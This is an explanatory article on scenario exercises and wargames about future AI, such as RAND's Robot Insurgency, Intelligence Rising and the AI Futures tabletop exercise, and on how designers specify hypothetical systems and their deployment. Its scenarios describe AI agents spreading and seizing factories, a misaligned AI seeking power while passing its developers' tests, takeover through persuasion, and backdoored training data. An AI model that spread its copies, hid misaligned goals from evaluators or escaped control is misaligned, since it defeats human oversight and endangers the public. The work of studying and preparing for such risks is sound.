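# Scenario exercises that assume future AI capabilities and deployment environments

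## What these exercises are and what they take for granted

A scenario exercise on future AI is a structured event in which people make decisions about an AI system that does not yet exist. RAND, an American policy research organisation, began running one called Robot Insurgency in spring 2025. In each of four sessions, 11 to 14 people spent two hours playing the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the President in a crisis. They first heard that a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and that nobody knew who had launched it. They then heard that autonomous AI agents were responsible, had spread through machinery across the world, and had begun to take over factories. No developer had built agents that could do this, but the players recommended responses as they would in a real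 crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) uses their discussions to list what the US government might want ready before such an attack.

Governments, research institutes and forecasters run these exercises to identify capabilities to build, information to collect, or plans to write before the situation in the scenario arises. A plan for responding to one kind of crisis is called a playbook. Smith and colleagues say RAND took up the method because the effects of advanced AI could be very large, but nobody can yet describe them closely enough to make policy for them in advance. They argue that US policy will therefore probably develop in response to crises, and that a government can prepare for crises without knowing which one will come.

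Some exercises about AI don't assume any future system. The Conversation's *How wargaming can help us prepare for modern crises* (2025) describes a RAND Europe game in which players chose between strict, moderate and minimal regulation of AI tools in health care, such as automated transcription of doctors' appointments. A player who doubts what a transcription tool can do can try one, an option the players of Robot Insurgency didn't have.

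### Exercises, wargames and tabletop exercises

"Exercise" is the broadest term and covers any structured event in which people make decisions within a described situation. The scenario is that situation, including the future facts it assumes. A run is one playing of an exercise with one group of participants. Military usage is often narrower. Wargamers at IDA, a research organisation that works for the US Department of Defense, reserve "exercise" for drills with real equipment and ships, which they distinguish from wargames. RAND's AI researchers use "exercise" and "game" for the same events.

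In a wargame, the players' decisions change what happens next, and someone or something opposes them. Peter Perla's *The Art of Wargaming* (1990) gives a standard definition of a wargame as a model of warfare without real forces, in which events both affect the players' decisions and are affected by them. CNA, a research centre that serves the US Navy, quotes this definition in its teaching. The definition in GAO's *Defense Analysis* (2023), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, also centres on players who make decisions and then face the consequences.

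A tabletop exercise is a discussion in which participants respond to a scenario, often one with a fixed course of events. In Robot Insurgency, for example, the AI agents appear in the second half regardless of what the players recommended in the first. The distinction between tabletop exercises and games is loose, however. Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game about a race between states and companies to build advanced AI. Its designers call it a tabletop exercise, although its teams compete and their moves change the story.

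A facilitator leads the discussion and draws answers out of the group. In Robot Insurgency, the facilitator also played the National Security Advisor, who had convened the meeting. When moves have consequences, somebody must decide what those consequences are, a procedure called adjudication. The facilitator of a small tabletop exercise can often adjudicate alone. Larger wargames may give the work to a white cell, meaning one or more people whose explicit role is to adjudicate. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024), which gives this definition, notes that a white cell helps when players might otherwise distrust the facilitator's rulings.

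Players in a matrix game settle much of the outcome by argument. One player states an action and why it should work, others say why it might fail, and an adjudicator rules. The course material *Wargaming for Security Analysis* teaches this sequence for a turn. Gruetzemacher and colleagues use "matrix game" for a more quantitative game, in which a matrix lists the resources behind each action and the adjudicator compares them.

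Scenario analysis does not require roles or moves. Analysts describe several futures that must be plausible but need not be likely, and ask how a plan or an organisation would fare in each. In spring 2025, the Canadian think tank CIGI and Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, spent a full day on scenarios for AI and national security. CIGI published the resulting report, *AI National Security Scenarios*.

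### Forecasts, simulations and tests

An exercise assumes that an event has happened and is used to explore what people would do about it, whereas a forecast gives the event a date or a probability. Rich Girven, who works on the RAND series, describes its goal as "not prediction but preparedness". The Hoover Institution, which is building an open archive of wargames, holds that wargames cannot predict what will happen in a conflict but can help explain why one outcome or another came about. Forecasters still draw on exercises. *AI 2027*, a narrative forecast of the path to superhuman AI, used about 25 of them. Choosing a scenario for any exercise also involves a rough judgement of likelihood, since an organiser who thought uncontrolled AI agents impossible would have no reason to prepare for them.

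A computer simulation calculates its results from rules, and an analyst can run it thousands of times, changing one input to trace its effect. In an exercise people make the decisions, so each run is slow and no two are alike, but the organisers get judgements that nobody knows how to write down as rules. The game designer Volko Ruhnke defends this trade-off by arguing that humans tend to be good simulators of humans. That argument supports having people play the ministers and generals in an AI exercise, but it is much weaker for the AI system, because anyone who plays that system or scripts its behaviour beforehand is simulating something that may be quite unlike a person.

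Tests of a real model provide evidence about that model. Evaluators set it tasks, record what it does, and can repeat the test if someone disputes the result. An exercise provides evidence about its participants: what they chose, what they asked for and where they disagreed. A national security game designer writing in War on the Rocks warns against expecting games to credibly predict a new weapon's performance, and recommends combining them with other methods. The same limit applies to AI. In Robot Insurgency, the organisers decided before the players arrived how well the agents would perform, so a group's failure to contain them is no evidence that real agents would escape containment.

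### Assumptions about capability and deployment

The assumed system is the future AI system that a scenario supposes to exist. A capability assumption is about what that system can do, how well and how fast. Robot Insurgency assumes, for example, that AI agents can spread through machinery worldwide and take control of factories without human direction. A deployment assumption is about who has the system, what it is connected to, and what defences and rules surround it. Smith and colleagues set their scenario 12 to 18 months ahead and told players to assume that technology and world politics would have changed little by then and that vulnerabilities would be comparable to today's.

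A scenario's capability assumptions can be wrong while its deployment assumptions are right, or the reverse. Agents might become as capable as the scenario assumes, but only years after operators have disconnected their water plants from the internet. Much weaker agents might do similar damage in a country that had connected everything and defended little of it. Tests of current models and forecasts of later ones help to judge capability assumptions, while judging deployment assumptions requires knowledge of laws, networks, companies and the habits of the people who run them.

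Organisers usually extrapolate their capability assumptions from frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. The models that qualify change from year to year.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no settled meaning. Smith and colleagues report that some definitions require an AI to perform every intellectual task a human can, at human level or better, while others are based on its ability to reach superhuman levels quickly. RAND's *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025), on a game about AGI and relations between states, describes AGI as extremely capable AI that matches humans across most, if not all, domains. A system that equalled people at nearly everything but could not plan a long research project might meet this definition and fail the one that requires every intellectual task. RAND's *Infinite Potential* report on economic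 and societal impacts still described AGI as hypothetical in 2026.

Because of this disagreement, the label "AGI" is of little use as a specification. Two exercises on AGI may assume very different systems, which would make their findings hard to compare. An organiser can avoid the dispute by listing the abilities the exercise assumes. Robot Insurgency belongs to a series on AGI, but its players face agents that break into computers, spread and act on their own. Those abilities matter to the crisis whether or not the agents count as AGI.

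### Which games can yield requirements

Wargames have three main uses, according to Lawfare: teaching, exploration and analysis. An event that teaches its players a great deal may tell nobody else what to build. Elizabeth Bartels, in a 2020 study that Gruetzemacher and colleagues summarise, distinguishes four types of game that can inform policy:

- System exploration games draw out experts' mental models of a policy problem and of how it may develop.
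- Alternative conditions games compare decisions under different circumstances, to find out which circumstances influence them.
- Innovation games look for new options that break with the status quo.
- Evaluation games judge the players' actions against a normative standard.

Innovation games lead most directly to requirements for capabilities and plans. A player who proposes an option that the government could not carry out has identified a missing capability or plan. System exploration games can yield requirements for information, because they bring out the questions on which experts' judgements depend. Robot Insurgency does some of both. Its organisers wanted to know what information the players were looking for and which capabilities and playbooks they wished they had.

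Neither type can establish that the missing thing would help. An alternative conditions game comes closer if some groups play with the capability and others without it. An evaluation game could compare the players' use of a draft playbook with a standard that the organisers had set beforehand. Even these games show an effect only inside the scenario. In the RAND paper *An Introduction to Analytic Gaming*, Schwabe (1994) held that a good game produces better understanding but that gaming is not a way of solving problems. If he is right, a requirement that comes out of an exercise is a hypothesis that other kinds of study have to test before anyone spends much money on it.

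### From nuclear war to AI

Herman Kahn, a strategist at RAND, pioneered scenario analysis in the 1960s, when analysts also began to game nuclear catastrophes. The oil company Royal Dutch Shell made the method famous in business. Gruetzemacher and colleagues, who sketch this history, trace Shell's approach to Kahn's work and credit scenario planning with helping the company come through the 1973 oil crisis much better than its competitors. That story did much to spread the method, though one success picked out afterwards is weak evidence that it works.

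RAND researchers developed the "Day After" format for national security crises, and a 2003 RAND book devotes a chapter to it. Players face a plausible crisis and reason through its implications and their response. Smith and colleagues modeled their AI exercises on this format, partly because a two-hour session that needs no preparation can reach many different groups.

Role-play about AI strategy began in July 2017. Owen Cotton-Barratt and Michael Page of the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, with Shahar Avin of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, tried an unstructured exercise that later grew into Intelligence Rising. *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) records that the RAND researcher Yuna Wong designed and ran wargames on the dangers of trusting AI too much.

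The number of exercises then rose steeply. RAND's *Infinite Potential* report on loss of control covers 26 games from June 2025 to February 2026. RAND's report on economic and societal impacts also covers 26, from April 2025 to May 2026, and some games may appear in both, since the two reports share a scenario. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI counts hundreds of runs, according to RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games*. AI companies have taken up the practice too. In October 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* relayed an Axios report that Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers were privately working through scenarios in which a rogue AI damages critical infrastructure. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed that the company holds preparedness exercises and said it does not treat the scenarios as inevitable.

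Scenario exercises about future AI rest on assumptions that are harder to check than those in earlier exercises about nuclear war and oil. Kahn could only guess how a nuclear war would unfold, but the weapons existed and governments had tested them. Shell's planners did not know the future price of oil, but they knew a good deal about wells, tankers and refineries. The result of an exercise on future AI depends on a system that nobody can inspect. If a player doubts that software agents could spread through the world's factories in a week, the facilitator can cite only the scenario. Agreement among the players is weak evidence for the assumption, since they have all heard the same briefing.

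This doubt makes the requirements uncertain too. If operators could stop agents like those in Robot Insurgency by isolating a few data centres, the government would need a quick way to find and isolate those centres, and could spend less on backup systems for the whole economy. If the agents could survive any shutdown officials could order, backup systems would matter a great deal, and a plan for isolating data centres might be of little use.

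## How an AI system that does not exist is specified

Robot Insurgency specified its AI agents in a briefing on what the agents had done. Stipulating a capability this way takes only a paragraph or two and gives every player the same information. The group can then use its time to discuss the response instead of arguing about whether such agents are possible. But if a decision depends on something the briefing left out, such as how quickly the agents can copy themselves to a new machine, the facilitator has to invent an answer or refuse to give one.

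The early games of Intelligence Rising relied even more on the facilitator. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2019) describes games in which players chose their own roles and could attempt anything they thought of. Each turn covered one or two years, and the facilitator began the next one with a "world update". In one game in Cambridge, three players played the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union. The final update, for 2035, put unemployment at 17.1% and reported that several sources had confirmed the development of AGI to the New York Times. The sources' confidence in the AGI's safety ranged from 25% to 75%.

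The label "AGI" specifies so little that the facilitator has to supply details such as the system's running costs from their own view of how AI works. Aware of this, Avin and colleagues kept up with AI research and asked players after each game to record any disagreement with how the facilitator had resolved their actions. Designers who want to settle more details beforehand have used cards, adjustable numbers, technology trees and a person who plays the AI.

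### Cards

In NATO's Disruptive Technology Assessment Game, officers and scientists judge military systems that nobody has built yet. The organisers describe each system on an "Idea of Systems" card. *Concept Development Assessment Games*, a set of slides by van Elst from the Dutch research organisation TNO, explains how the game is played. A blue team and a red team, each with operational and technical experts, receive a planning task within a scripted scenario. Each team chooses cards that would help and includes those systems in its plan. A panel called the challenge board then leads a confrontation between the plans and a discussion of the systems. If neither team picks a particular card, the organisers learn that either its system did not help with the task or the players could not see how it would.

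Defence R&D Canada, the research agency of the Canadian defence department, turned the first step, inventing the systems, into a game of its own. *2010 Methodology for Assessing Disruptions (MAD) Game Part I Report and Analysis* (Adlakha-Hutcheon, Hazen and colleagues, 2012) describes how 24 participants spent two days in Ottawa making cards for these systems. Two "Purple" teams of scientists, each with a military adviser, thought up systems that could help Canadian forces between 2020 and 2030. A Red team of officers, with a scientific adviser, played the enemy. The organisers set five problems in the Horn of Africa, including a kidnapping, piracy and cyberattacks on military command systems. They also supplied a list of seven technologies to draw on, such as very small satellites and quantum computing. One team also used AI, which was not on the list.

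A card was usually a single page that described a piece of equipment as if soldiers already had it in the field. It could also describe a "softer" system of social or diplomatic influence. The template had room for pictures, references and the countermoves an enemy might make. After writing its cards for a problem, each Purple team presented them to the Red team, which tried to defeat the systems while referees allowed or disallowed the moves. The Purple teams produced 18 cards and the Red team 13. Participants then wrote another 16 on their own, which the Red team had no chance to attack, bringing the total to 47.

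The card that used AI came from the cyberattack problem. One Purple team proposed a military network with an AI immune system that would recognise and fight computer viruses. The AI would also find and disable any machine that was trying to break in, for example by switching off its fans. The Red team replied that it would make its attack appear to come from another machine. If the Red team had already hijacked some of the defenders' computers, the AI might attack its own side. The Purple team conceded this and also admitted that the AI could damage the computers of people who did not know an attacker was using them.

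The exchange showed that the inventors had not settled how often the AI would misidentify the attacker. An AI that almost never made this mistake might be worth the risk, while an enemy could turn one that was often wrong against its owners. The officers had no system to test. They found the gap by thinking as an enemy would, but nobody in the room could know what the error rate would be.

The Red team found other weaknesses outside the technology. Three of the Purple cards described ways to detect the mood or intentions of a crowd in a refugee camp from its communications or from bodily signs such as heat. The Red team pointed out that these systems need a baseline of normal behaviour, and that the team could prevent one from forming by repeatedly causing disturbances. The same tactic might work against an AI that looks for unusual activity on a network.

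The card format puts few limits on what inventors can claim. One participant proposed an unlimited power supply running on dark energy, the unexplained cause of the universe's accelerating expansion. The Red team never challenged it because it was one of the 16 individual cards. The other Purple team claimed that a set of mostly familiar measures, including encryption, firewalls and virus scans, would protect command networks almost totally. The officers accepted that the command networks could be protected but asked about the wider internet. An inventor of an AI card could also write "finds all software vulnerabilities", and only a challenger who knew the subject would object. Some participants in Ottawa had trouble with the cyberattack problem because they did not work in computer security.

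The two Purple teams also produced very similar cards. Adlakha-Hutcheon and colleagues suggest that this may be because the teams had read the same material and had a similar mix of expertise. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that such systems will appear.

The confrontations also often failed to test what they were meant to. When the Purple teams designed roads full of sensors, the Red team attacked the banks that paid for construction, which seemed to surprise the Purple teams. A real enemy might well do this, but the group learned little about the sensors. The organisers recommended that future Red teams attack the card directly and point out only the obvious ways around it. Both sides would then repair the system together. Van Elst goes further, telling players that these games have no winners or losers. Attacks on an AI defence and attacks that avoid it both matter, since even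 a defence that works perfectly is of little use if an enemy can ignore it. An organiser could run the two kinds of attack in separate rounds.

Time was the most common complaint. The 26 feedback forms included a question about whether the game had enabled participants to develop systems from the listed technologies. Nine answers were yes, seven were no, six were maybe and four were left blank. The organisers concluded that teams needed at least 90 minutes per problem before they faced the Red team. They treated the 47 cards as input for a second part, in which officers would make plans with and without them. For NORDEFCO's *Emerging technology concepts and defence planning in the Nordic countries*, analysts selected the 11 cards with the highest overall impact in a series of games and assessed those systems further.

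### Adjustable numbers

A card might describe a powered exoskeleton that lets a soldier carry "much more", which could mean very different loads. New Techno War, a Swiss tabletop wargame, raises the question of whether a soldier who can carry 50 kg today should carry 80 kg or 800 kg with the exoskeleton. At 80 kg, a squad takes more water and ammunition and otherwise works much as before. At 800 kg, each soldier can move a load that now needs a vehicle, and an army might reconsider its trucks, its heavy weapons and the size of its squads.

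Helvetia Games developed New Techno War with armasuisse, the Swiss defence procurement office. IDSIA and armasuisse, which adapted the game for computers, describe its purpose as understanding the strengths and weaknesses of future systems in tactical situations, rather than winning. Sommer, Ladetto and Rüegsegger (2021) explain the reasoning behind it in *Heute spielen, morgen gewinnen* ("Play today, win tomorrow"). They argue that what a technology changes matters more than how it works. They add that armed forces, unlike civilian customers, are unwilling to buy half-finished products to try them out. An army that wants to know a system's value before the system exists therefore has to simulate it.

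Numbers suit this purpose because a designer can state an effect without explaining the mechanism. Players can use the figure of an 80 kg load without knowing how the exoskeleton's motors work. They can also question the figure, and the designer can replace it without rewriting the rest of the scenario. Disagreements are then about a specific load, which engineers can discuss, rather than about whether exoskeletons are "realistic".

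The Swiss Army Staff helped choose the scenarios and technologies in New Techno War, and experts at armasuisse validated the technical parameters. Sommer and colleagues claim that the resulting virtual world yields realistic predictions for the coming years. But in the same article they call the game very abstract and not directly applicable to realistic scenarios, which is partly why they moved on to a computer simulation of air defence. The claim of realistic predictions is harder to accept, because validating a system that nobody has built can only mean that experts found the numbers reasonable, and these experts worked for the office that had developed the game.

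The technique is harder to apply to AI because an AI agent's ability has no agreed unit, unlike an exoskeleton's load. The nearest equivalent is a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. An agent with an eight-hour horizon at 50% would complete half of the tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. But the figure depends on the kind of task. The same agent might do well at writing software and badly at persuading an engineer to reveal a password, and players would not see this difference from a single number.

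Extreme values also cause problems with the rules. A designer who expects soldiers to carry 50 to 80 kg may write no rule for a soldier carrying a weapon meant for a vehicle, but players would quickly want that rule if a soldier could carry 800 kg. A designer could also multiply an AI agent's speed by a hundred on its data sheet while each of the human players' turns still represented a day. Unless the agent got more actions per turn, most of the extra speed would have no effect on play.

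### Technology trees

Cards and numbers describe systems that already exist in the scenario, but in the structured version of Intelligence Rising, the players have to develop the AI themselves. The rules specify what must come before it. Eight players form four teams. The United States and China each have a president and a defence chief, and the companies Alphabet and Tencent each have a chief executive and a head of AI research. Each turn, the players negotiate and then choose public and secret actions.

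Each organisation has a limited supply of "talent", which stands for skilled AI workers. It can assign talent to research, which unlocks new technologies, or to development, which turns them into products and capabilities. Players roll one die for each unit of talent on a project to find out whether it succeeds. Research follows a technology tree, in which a team cannot start on a later technology until somebody has made progress on the earlier ones it depends on. Each product has a card that lists the technology it requires and its effect on the game's parameters.

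In the fuller rules that Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe, teams commit to their moves before learning what the others have chosen. Each team gets only two policy actions per turn, so it cannot deal with every problem at once. The game tracks a budget and soft, hard and cyber power. Players therefore experience the future AI as something they spent resources to get. If a company builds a powerful system, its rivals can ask what research it gave up, and a government that missed the early steps can see why it is behind.

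Designers who use a technology tree must also state assumptions that a briefing can leave out. An arrow from one technology to another means that the second requires the first, and a critic can dispute that claim without rejecting the whole scenario. However, players can develop only the technologies on the chart. The designers of Intelligence Rising, for example, had modelled a boom in AI products but did not specifically anticipate the release of ChatGPT and the burst of interest that followed.

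Detail can also make a game harder to play. Avin and colleagues found that the growing number of options could overwhelm players as more AI capabilities became available. The designers later reduced the tree to two lanes of rising levels. One lane represents AI that models language and the world. The other represents reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, in increasingly complex environments. The lanes are easier to follow, but a level is less specific than a box on the tree. Players who reach the next level of language ability know that their AI has improved, but they may still need the facilitator to decide whether it can now run a cyberattack from start to finish.

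The designers also had to decide how fast the technologies would arrive. They chose a pace faster than their own median estimates, partly to make players consider that progress might surprise them and partly because a shorter period kept the world's politics recognisable throughout the game. Gruetzemacher and colleagues later judged that the faster pace had been more accurate than the median estimates. This is the designers' own assessment and covers only the speed of progress, so the order of the technologies on the tree could still be wrong.

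The tree largely left out safety, the attribute that could matter most at the end of the game. The later version includes predefined "concerns", which are harmful consequences of AI that players can try to prevent. But when a team built a highly advanced system, the facilitator still decided how safe it was, and different facilitators did this in slightly different ways.

### A person who plays the AI

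In the tabletop exercise run by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, one participant plays the AI and draws its goals from a distribution. The goals may be aligned, meaning those its developers intended, misaligned, or a combination of the two. Other participants play governments, AI companies and people who work on AI safety, and they have to judge the AI by its behaviour, as they would a real one.

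In one run, the AI's player had it seek power within certain ethical limits. The American companies' players tested it mainly for flagrant misconduct, which this AI would have avoided anyway, so they failed to notice that its goals were misaligned. This failure arose from their choice of tests and the goals the AI's player pursued, so a designer did not have to think of it beforehand and write it into a briefing.

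This AI also wanted to follow its developer's published rules of behaviour. The participants used OpenAI's actual rules as a reference, and the player ranked principles such as human rights first, followed by obedience to the system prompt, which is the set of standing instructions an operator gives an AI. When a power struggle broke out inside an American AI company, it mattered who physically controlled the computers and wrote the prompt. The AI's specified goals gave those people power over it, and the players had to find out who they were.

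One player has to represent many copies of an AI. In this run, the player represented several AIs with different system prompts, which often came into conflict. One company's AIs began as about a fifth of the world's total and at one point made up slightly more than half. The five largest groups held roughly 90% of the computing power and money available to AIs. This concentration is the best justification for using a single player, because the many smaller AIs had little influence on the outcome. If computing power were spread widely, thousands of AIs with separate goals might matter, and no single player could represent them.

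Players also cannot perform abilities they lack, so someone playing a superhumanly persuasive AI has to announce what the AI attempts, and the group has to accept that it worked. In the AI Futures exercise, an AI can take over the world through persuasion fairly early in the game, before it is superhuman at persuading people. No one knows whether real AIs will ever be that persuasive, and it can't be settled by how persuasive the player is.

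The distribution of goals is itself an assumption. If half of the possible draws are misaligned, an organiser who runs the exercise four times has a (1/2)⁴ = 1/16 chance of never seeing a misaligned AI. Random draws help keep the players uncertain, but an organiser who can run the exercise only a few times and needs to see how players respond to misalignment would do better to assign the goals and keep them secret.

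### One agent in five formats

A scenario might involve an AI agent that breaks into company networks without human direction and installs copies of itself on the machines it captures. The briefing might say that such agents have entered 300 water utilities in a week and that nobody knows who controls them. Players can infer that the agents work, but not how reliably. The agents could have needed 400 attempts or three million, and the right response differs greatly between these cases. Agents that needed 400 are formidable, while agents that needed three million are weak enough that most utilities could probably keep them out with ordinary precautions.

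A card might describe the same system as a "self-spreading intrusion agent" that "captures a target network and recruits its machines". The inventor would name the technologies the agent uses and the mission it serves. Cards usually describe equipment that belongs to one side, so the inventor would probably assume that the agent does what its owner wants. A good red team would ask what happens if the defenders disconnect the network, or build a fake one to waste the agent's time. In response, the inventor might add that the agent can work offline, but the card still wouldn't need to include a success rate.

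A designer who specifies an AI system with adjustable numbers has to choose a value for each, whereas averbal description such as "spreads quickly" can cover very different outcomes. Suppose there are 100 copies at the start, each copy attacks one network every six hours, 30% of attacks succeed, and each success adds one copy. If nobody removes any copies and the copies do not run out of targets, their number grows by a factor of 1.3 every six hours. After a week, or 28 such periods, there are 100 × 1.3²⁸, or about 155,000 copies. With a success rate of 5%, there are about 390.

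The designer must also decide whether somebody pays for the agents' computing or the agents run on machines they have captured, because a government could trace and freeze payments only in the first case. Over that week, the agents with the 30% rate would make about 516,000 attacks, which would cost roughly $5 million at $10 of computing per attack.

Even a stated success rate can be ambiguous. A 30% rate could mean that every attack on any network has a 30% chance of success, so an agent that tries the same network ten times gets in with a probability of 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. It could also mean that the agent can exploit a weakness in 30% of networks and the rest are immune. Repeated attempts on the same network then don't help, and the government's most urgent task is to find and repair the vulnerable networks.

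The designer would place the agent on a technology tree behind its prerequisites, perhaps software that finds vulnerabilities and AI that can pursue a plan for days. Suppose a team rolls one die per unit of talent each turn and develops the agent if any die shows a six. With one unit of talent, its chance per turn is 17%, and with three units it is 1 − (5/6)³, or 42%. These rules specify the resources needed to develop the agent and roughly when it will appear, but the designer can leave undecided how well it works and what resources it needs to run.

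If a person plays the agent, the designer has to write the agent's possible goals, such as spreading only where the owner permits or avoiding shutdown whatever the consequences. The player then decides whether the agent attacks at once or hides for a month, a choice that the other formats would usually leave to the designer or the agent's owner. Without a data sheet, however, the player has to improvise the agent's speed and success rate, and may do so differently in the next run.

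| Format | Reliability | Speed | Cost | Number of copies | Goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Briefing | Implied by past successes | Implied by the dates of events | Usually absent | Often vague | Often unknown on purpose |
| Card | Absent unless a challenger asks | Absent unless a challenger asks | Usually absent | Usually absent | Assumed to be the owner's |
| Adjustable numbers | Stated | Stated | Stated | Stated | Absent |
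| Technology tree | Left to product cards or the facilitator | Pace of development only | Development only | Usually absent | Left to the facilitator |
| Human player | Improvised | Improvised | Partly set by available computing power | Partly set by available computing power | Stated before play |

Designers can combine formats. For example, a person could play the agent from a sheet that fixes its success rate, speed and number of copies, while the draw fixes its goals. This takes more preparation, and the person would need help with the arithmetic during play. But two facilitators would then run the same agent and give players the same answer about how fast it spreads.

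How fast the agent spreads also depends on the defence. If defenders delete 5% of all copies every six hours, the agent with the 5% success rate stops growing in number, because 1.05 × 0.95 is slightly less than one. The agent with the 30% rate still reaches about 37,000 copies by the end of the week.

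## How the world around the assumed system is set

The share of copies that defenders delete, 5% in this example, is a deployment assumption. If they could delete 30% every six hours, even the copies of the agent with the 30% success rate would dwindle without any change to the agent itself, because 1.3 × 0.7 is less than one.

A designer has to decide at least seven things about the world around the assumed system: who holds the system, whether its weights are public, which tools and infrastructure it can reach, how many people use it, whether defenders have an equally capable system, what the law allows, and the state of domestic and international politics. If the briefing omits one of these, players will guess, and their guesses may differ.

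Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy of them and enough hardware can run the model. A developer that keeps its weights closed runs the model on computers it controls, so it can monitor use and block accounts. Once the weights are open, nobody can recall them.

A scenario can also assume that a model is only partly open. In *The future of AI*, a set of scenarios from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, a fictional company called OmniAI publishes a model's weights in late 2027. It withholds the software that turns the model into a reliable agent and adds guardrails against malicious retraining. Enthusiasts soon write their own agent software. By December a research group has broken the guardrails without making the model any worse, and uncensored copies spread. The term "open weights" covers the model both before and after the guardrails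 are broken, although the two situations would present a minister with very different problems.

Who holds the system also affects what a government can do. Policy Horizons Canada (2025), the Canadian government's foresight office, suggests that open-source AI could erode advantages that states have traditionally held, such as surveillance, and that private AI firms could become the main players in cybersecurity and intelligence. A designer who gives the best system to the government should therefore explain how the government got it.

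Defenders' access can vary by country. In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Mythos but kept it from the public because it feared the model could find and exploit flaws in the world's networks. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the UK's AI institute was the only government body outside the United States that could test it. *Europe should blame itself for its Mythos exclusion*, published by the European policy think tank CEPA, argues that the European Union had legal authority over AI but no testing body that companies and security agencies trusted. A scenario that gives "governments" access to a model like Mythos would hide this difference.

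Defenders who have permission to use a model may still find that it refuses to help. When Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, investigated an attack on its own systems in 2026, the safety guardrails of Western commercial models blocked its requests. It ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on its own machines instead, according to CEPA's *Cybersecurity: let's not tie defenders' hands*. A designer should therefore state whether the defenders' model will do defensive work when asked.

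The connections between systems in a scenario determine how far an attack can spread. In February 2025 the French cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, held a crisis exercise at the AI Action Summit in Paris. The organisers' briefing, *AI & Cyber* (2025), names an airport, an AI supplier and a company called Novatrade Capital as victims, and it lists office systems, business systems, AI systems and security cameras separately. The attacker gets in, moves between systems, poisons an AI model's training data and later triggers a backdoor. If a designer removed the link between the first system and the training data, they would have to give the attacker another route.

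The number of users matters most when misuse is rare. If one user in 100,000 wants to attack a power grid, a service with 1,000 customers will probably have none, while a service with 100 million will have about 1,000. Law and politics limit the response. A cabinet may want to close a data centre but have no power to do so, or the data centre may be in a country that won't help.

### Everything else stays as it is today

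RAND settles most of these matters in its AGI exercises by keeping everything the scenario does not mention as it is in the current year. If a player asks whether the President can order a cloud company to shut down a data centre, the answer depends on the law in force on the day of the session. Smith and colleagues chose a horizon of 12 to 18 months because AI is improving fast and they wanted to explore what a crisis could look like soon.

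The rule also makes it easier for players to take part without preparation. A Treasury official already knows how the Treasury works, and a former ambassador knows who would take a call from Washington. If the scenario were set in 2040, the designers would have to describe the economy, the alliances and the law, and the players would have to remember it all while arguing about the crisis.

But what "today" means depends on when the exercise is run. Players in May 2025 and May 2026 could have read the same briefing and pictured different worlds, since only the later players could have known that Anthropic had held back Mythos. Organisers who pool runs from different months should record what changed between them.

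The main drawback of RAND's rule appears when a scenario adds a large jump in capability. Agents that could take over factories, as in Robot Insurgency, would probably come after weaker agents that had broken into a few. By then some operators might have disconnected their machines, and legislators might have given officials emergency powers. Under the rule none of this has happened, so the players face a future system with present-day defences. They may then ask for capabilities that somebody would already have built in response to the weaker attacks.

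The rule can also make the crisis look milder than it would be, because companies might spend those 12 to 18 months connecting more of their equipment to AI, which would leave them more exposed than they are today. CIGI argues that even if AI capabilities had frozen at their 2026 level, the world would probably still have gone through an unprecedented transformation as people put existing systems to use, much as electricity took years to change how businesses worked. The rule leaves out both the new defences and the new dependence, and which matters more will differ between, say, a bank and a water company.

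The rule is easiest to defend when the jump takes everyone by surprise, because nobody has had time to adapt. If the jump would come with warning, a designer could keep the rule and add a few exceptions to the briefing, such as that only the largest utilities have installed manual controls. Each exception takes time to explain, and players may dispute it.

### FlowGPT

RAND Europe, the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a research institute in Quebec, changed the world around the model during their exercises. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three sessions with senior government policymakers in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each session, 15 to 20 officials played cabinet members over two turns. The organisers used RAND's "Day After" format and based the exercises on the 2026 International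 AI Safety Report.

In the first turn, criminals are using a fictional frontier model called FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks. The state has publicly backed and funded its developer, which gives the cabinet some influence over the company. But to act against it, ministers would have to admit a failure of governance and accept the political and economic damage of turning on a national champion. They also have no trustworthy way to assess the model independently, so they depend on the developer's account of the risks, which may be biased.

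In the second turn, a competing model appears with equal capabilities, open weights and few safety constraints. The cabinet can no longer solve the problem by pressing FlowGPT's developer to tighten its safeguards or block criminals, because the criminals can run the other model themselves.

The officials spent much of their time discussing when a rising number of attacks becomes a national crisis. Because they had not agreed on thresholds beforehand, they debated what they were facing instead of responding to it. They also disagreed about whether to share threat intelligence only with a few trusted allies or more widely, possibly including adversaries. Their proposals for protecting critical infrastructure ranged from restricting access to the model to staging mock attacks on important systems. They also discussed how the attention and money the emergency brought could be used for lasting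 preparation.

Shamir and colleagues list six priorities that came out of the sessions:

- escalation thresholds that governments agree in advance
- systematic reviews of how exposed infrastructure and government systems are to AI-enabled attacks
- independent technical capacity to evaluate AI risks
- specific, practical advice for those most exposed, which participants preferred to broad warnings or silence
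- international arrangements that can start quickly, because negotiations during the crisis were too slow
- structured flows of information from developers to government, with public funding and procurement as leverage

The change in access affects some of these priorities more than others. Thresholds and reviews of exposure are useful in both turns, since it makes little difference to a hospital which model the attackers used. Leverage through public funding is much less useful once the criminals switch to a model whose developer the state does not fund. Independent evaluation may become easier, because government experts can download an open-weight model and test it without the developer's cooperation, though they still need the skills and hardware to do so.

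The competitor that players meet in the second turn has open weights and fewer safeguards, and by then they have already spent a turn on the crisis. A cabinet that became gloomier in the second turn might have been reacting to any of these differences.

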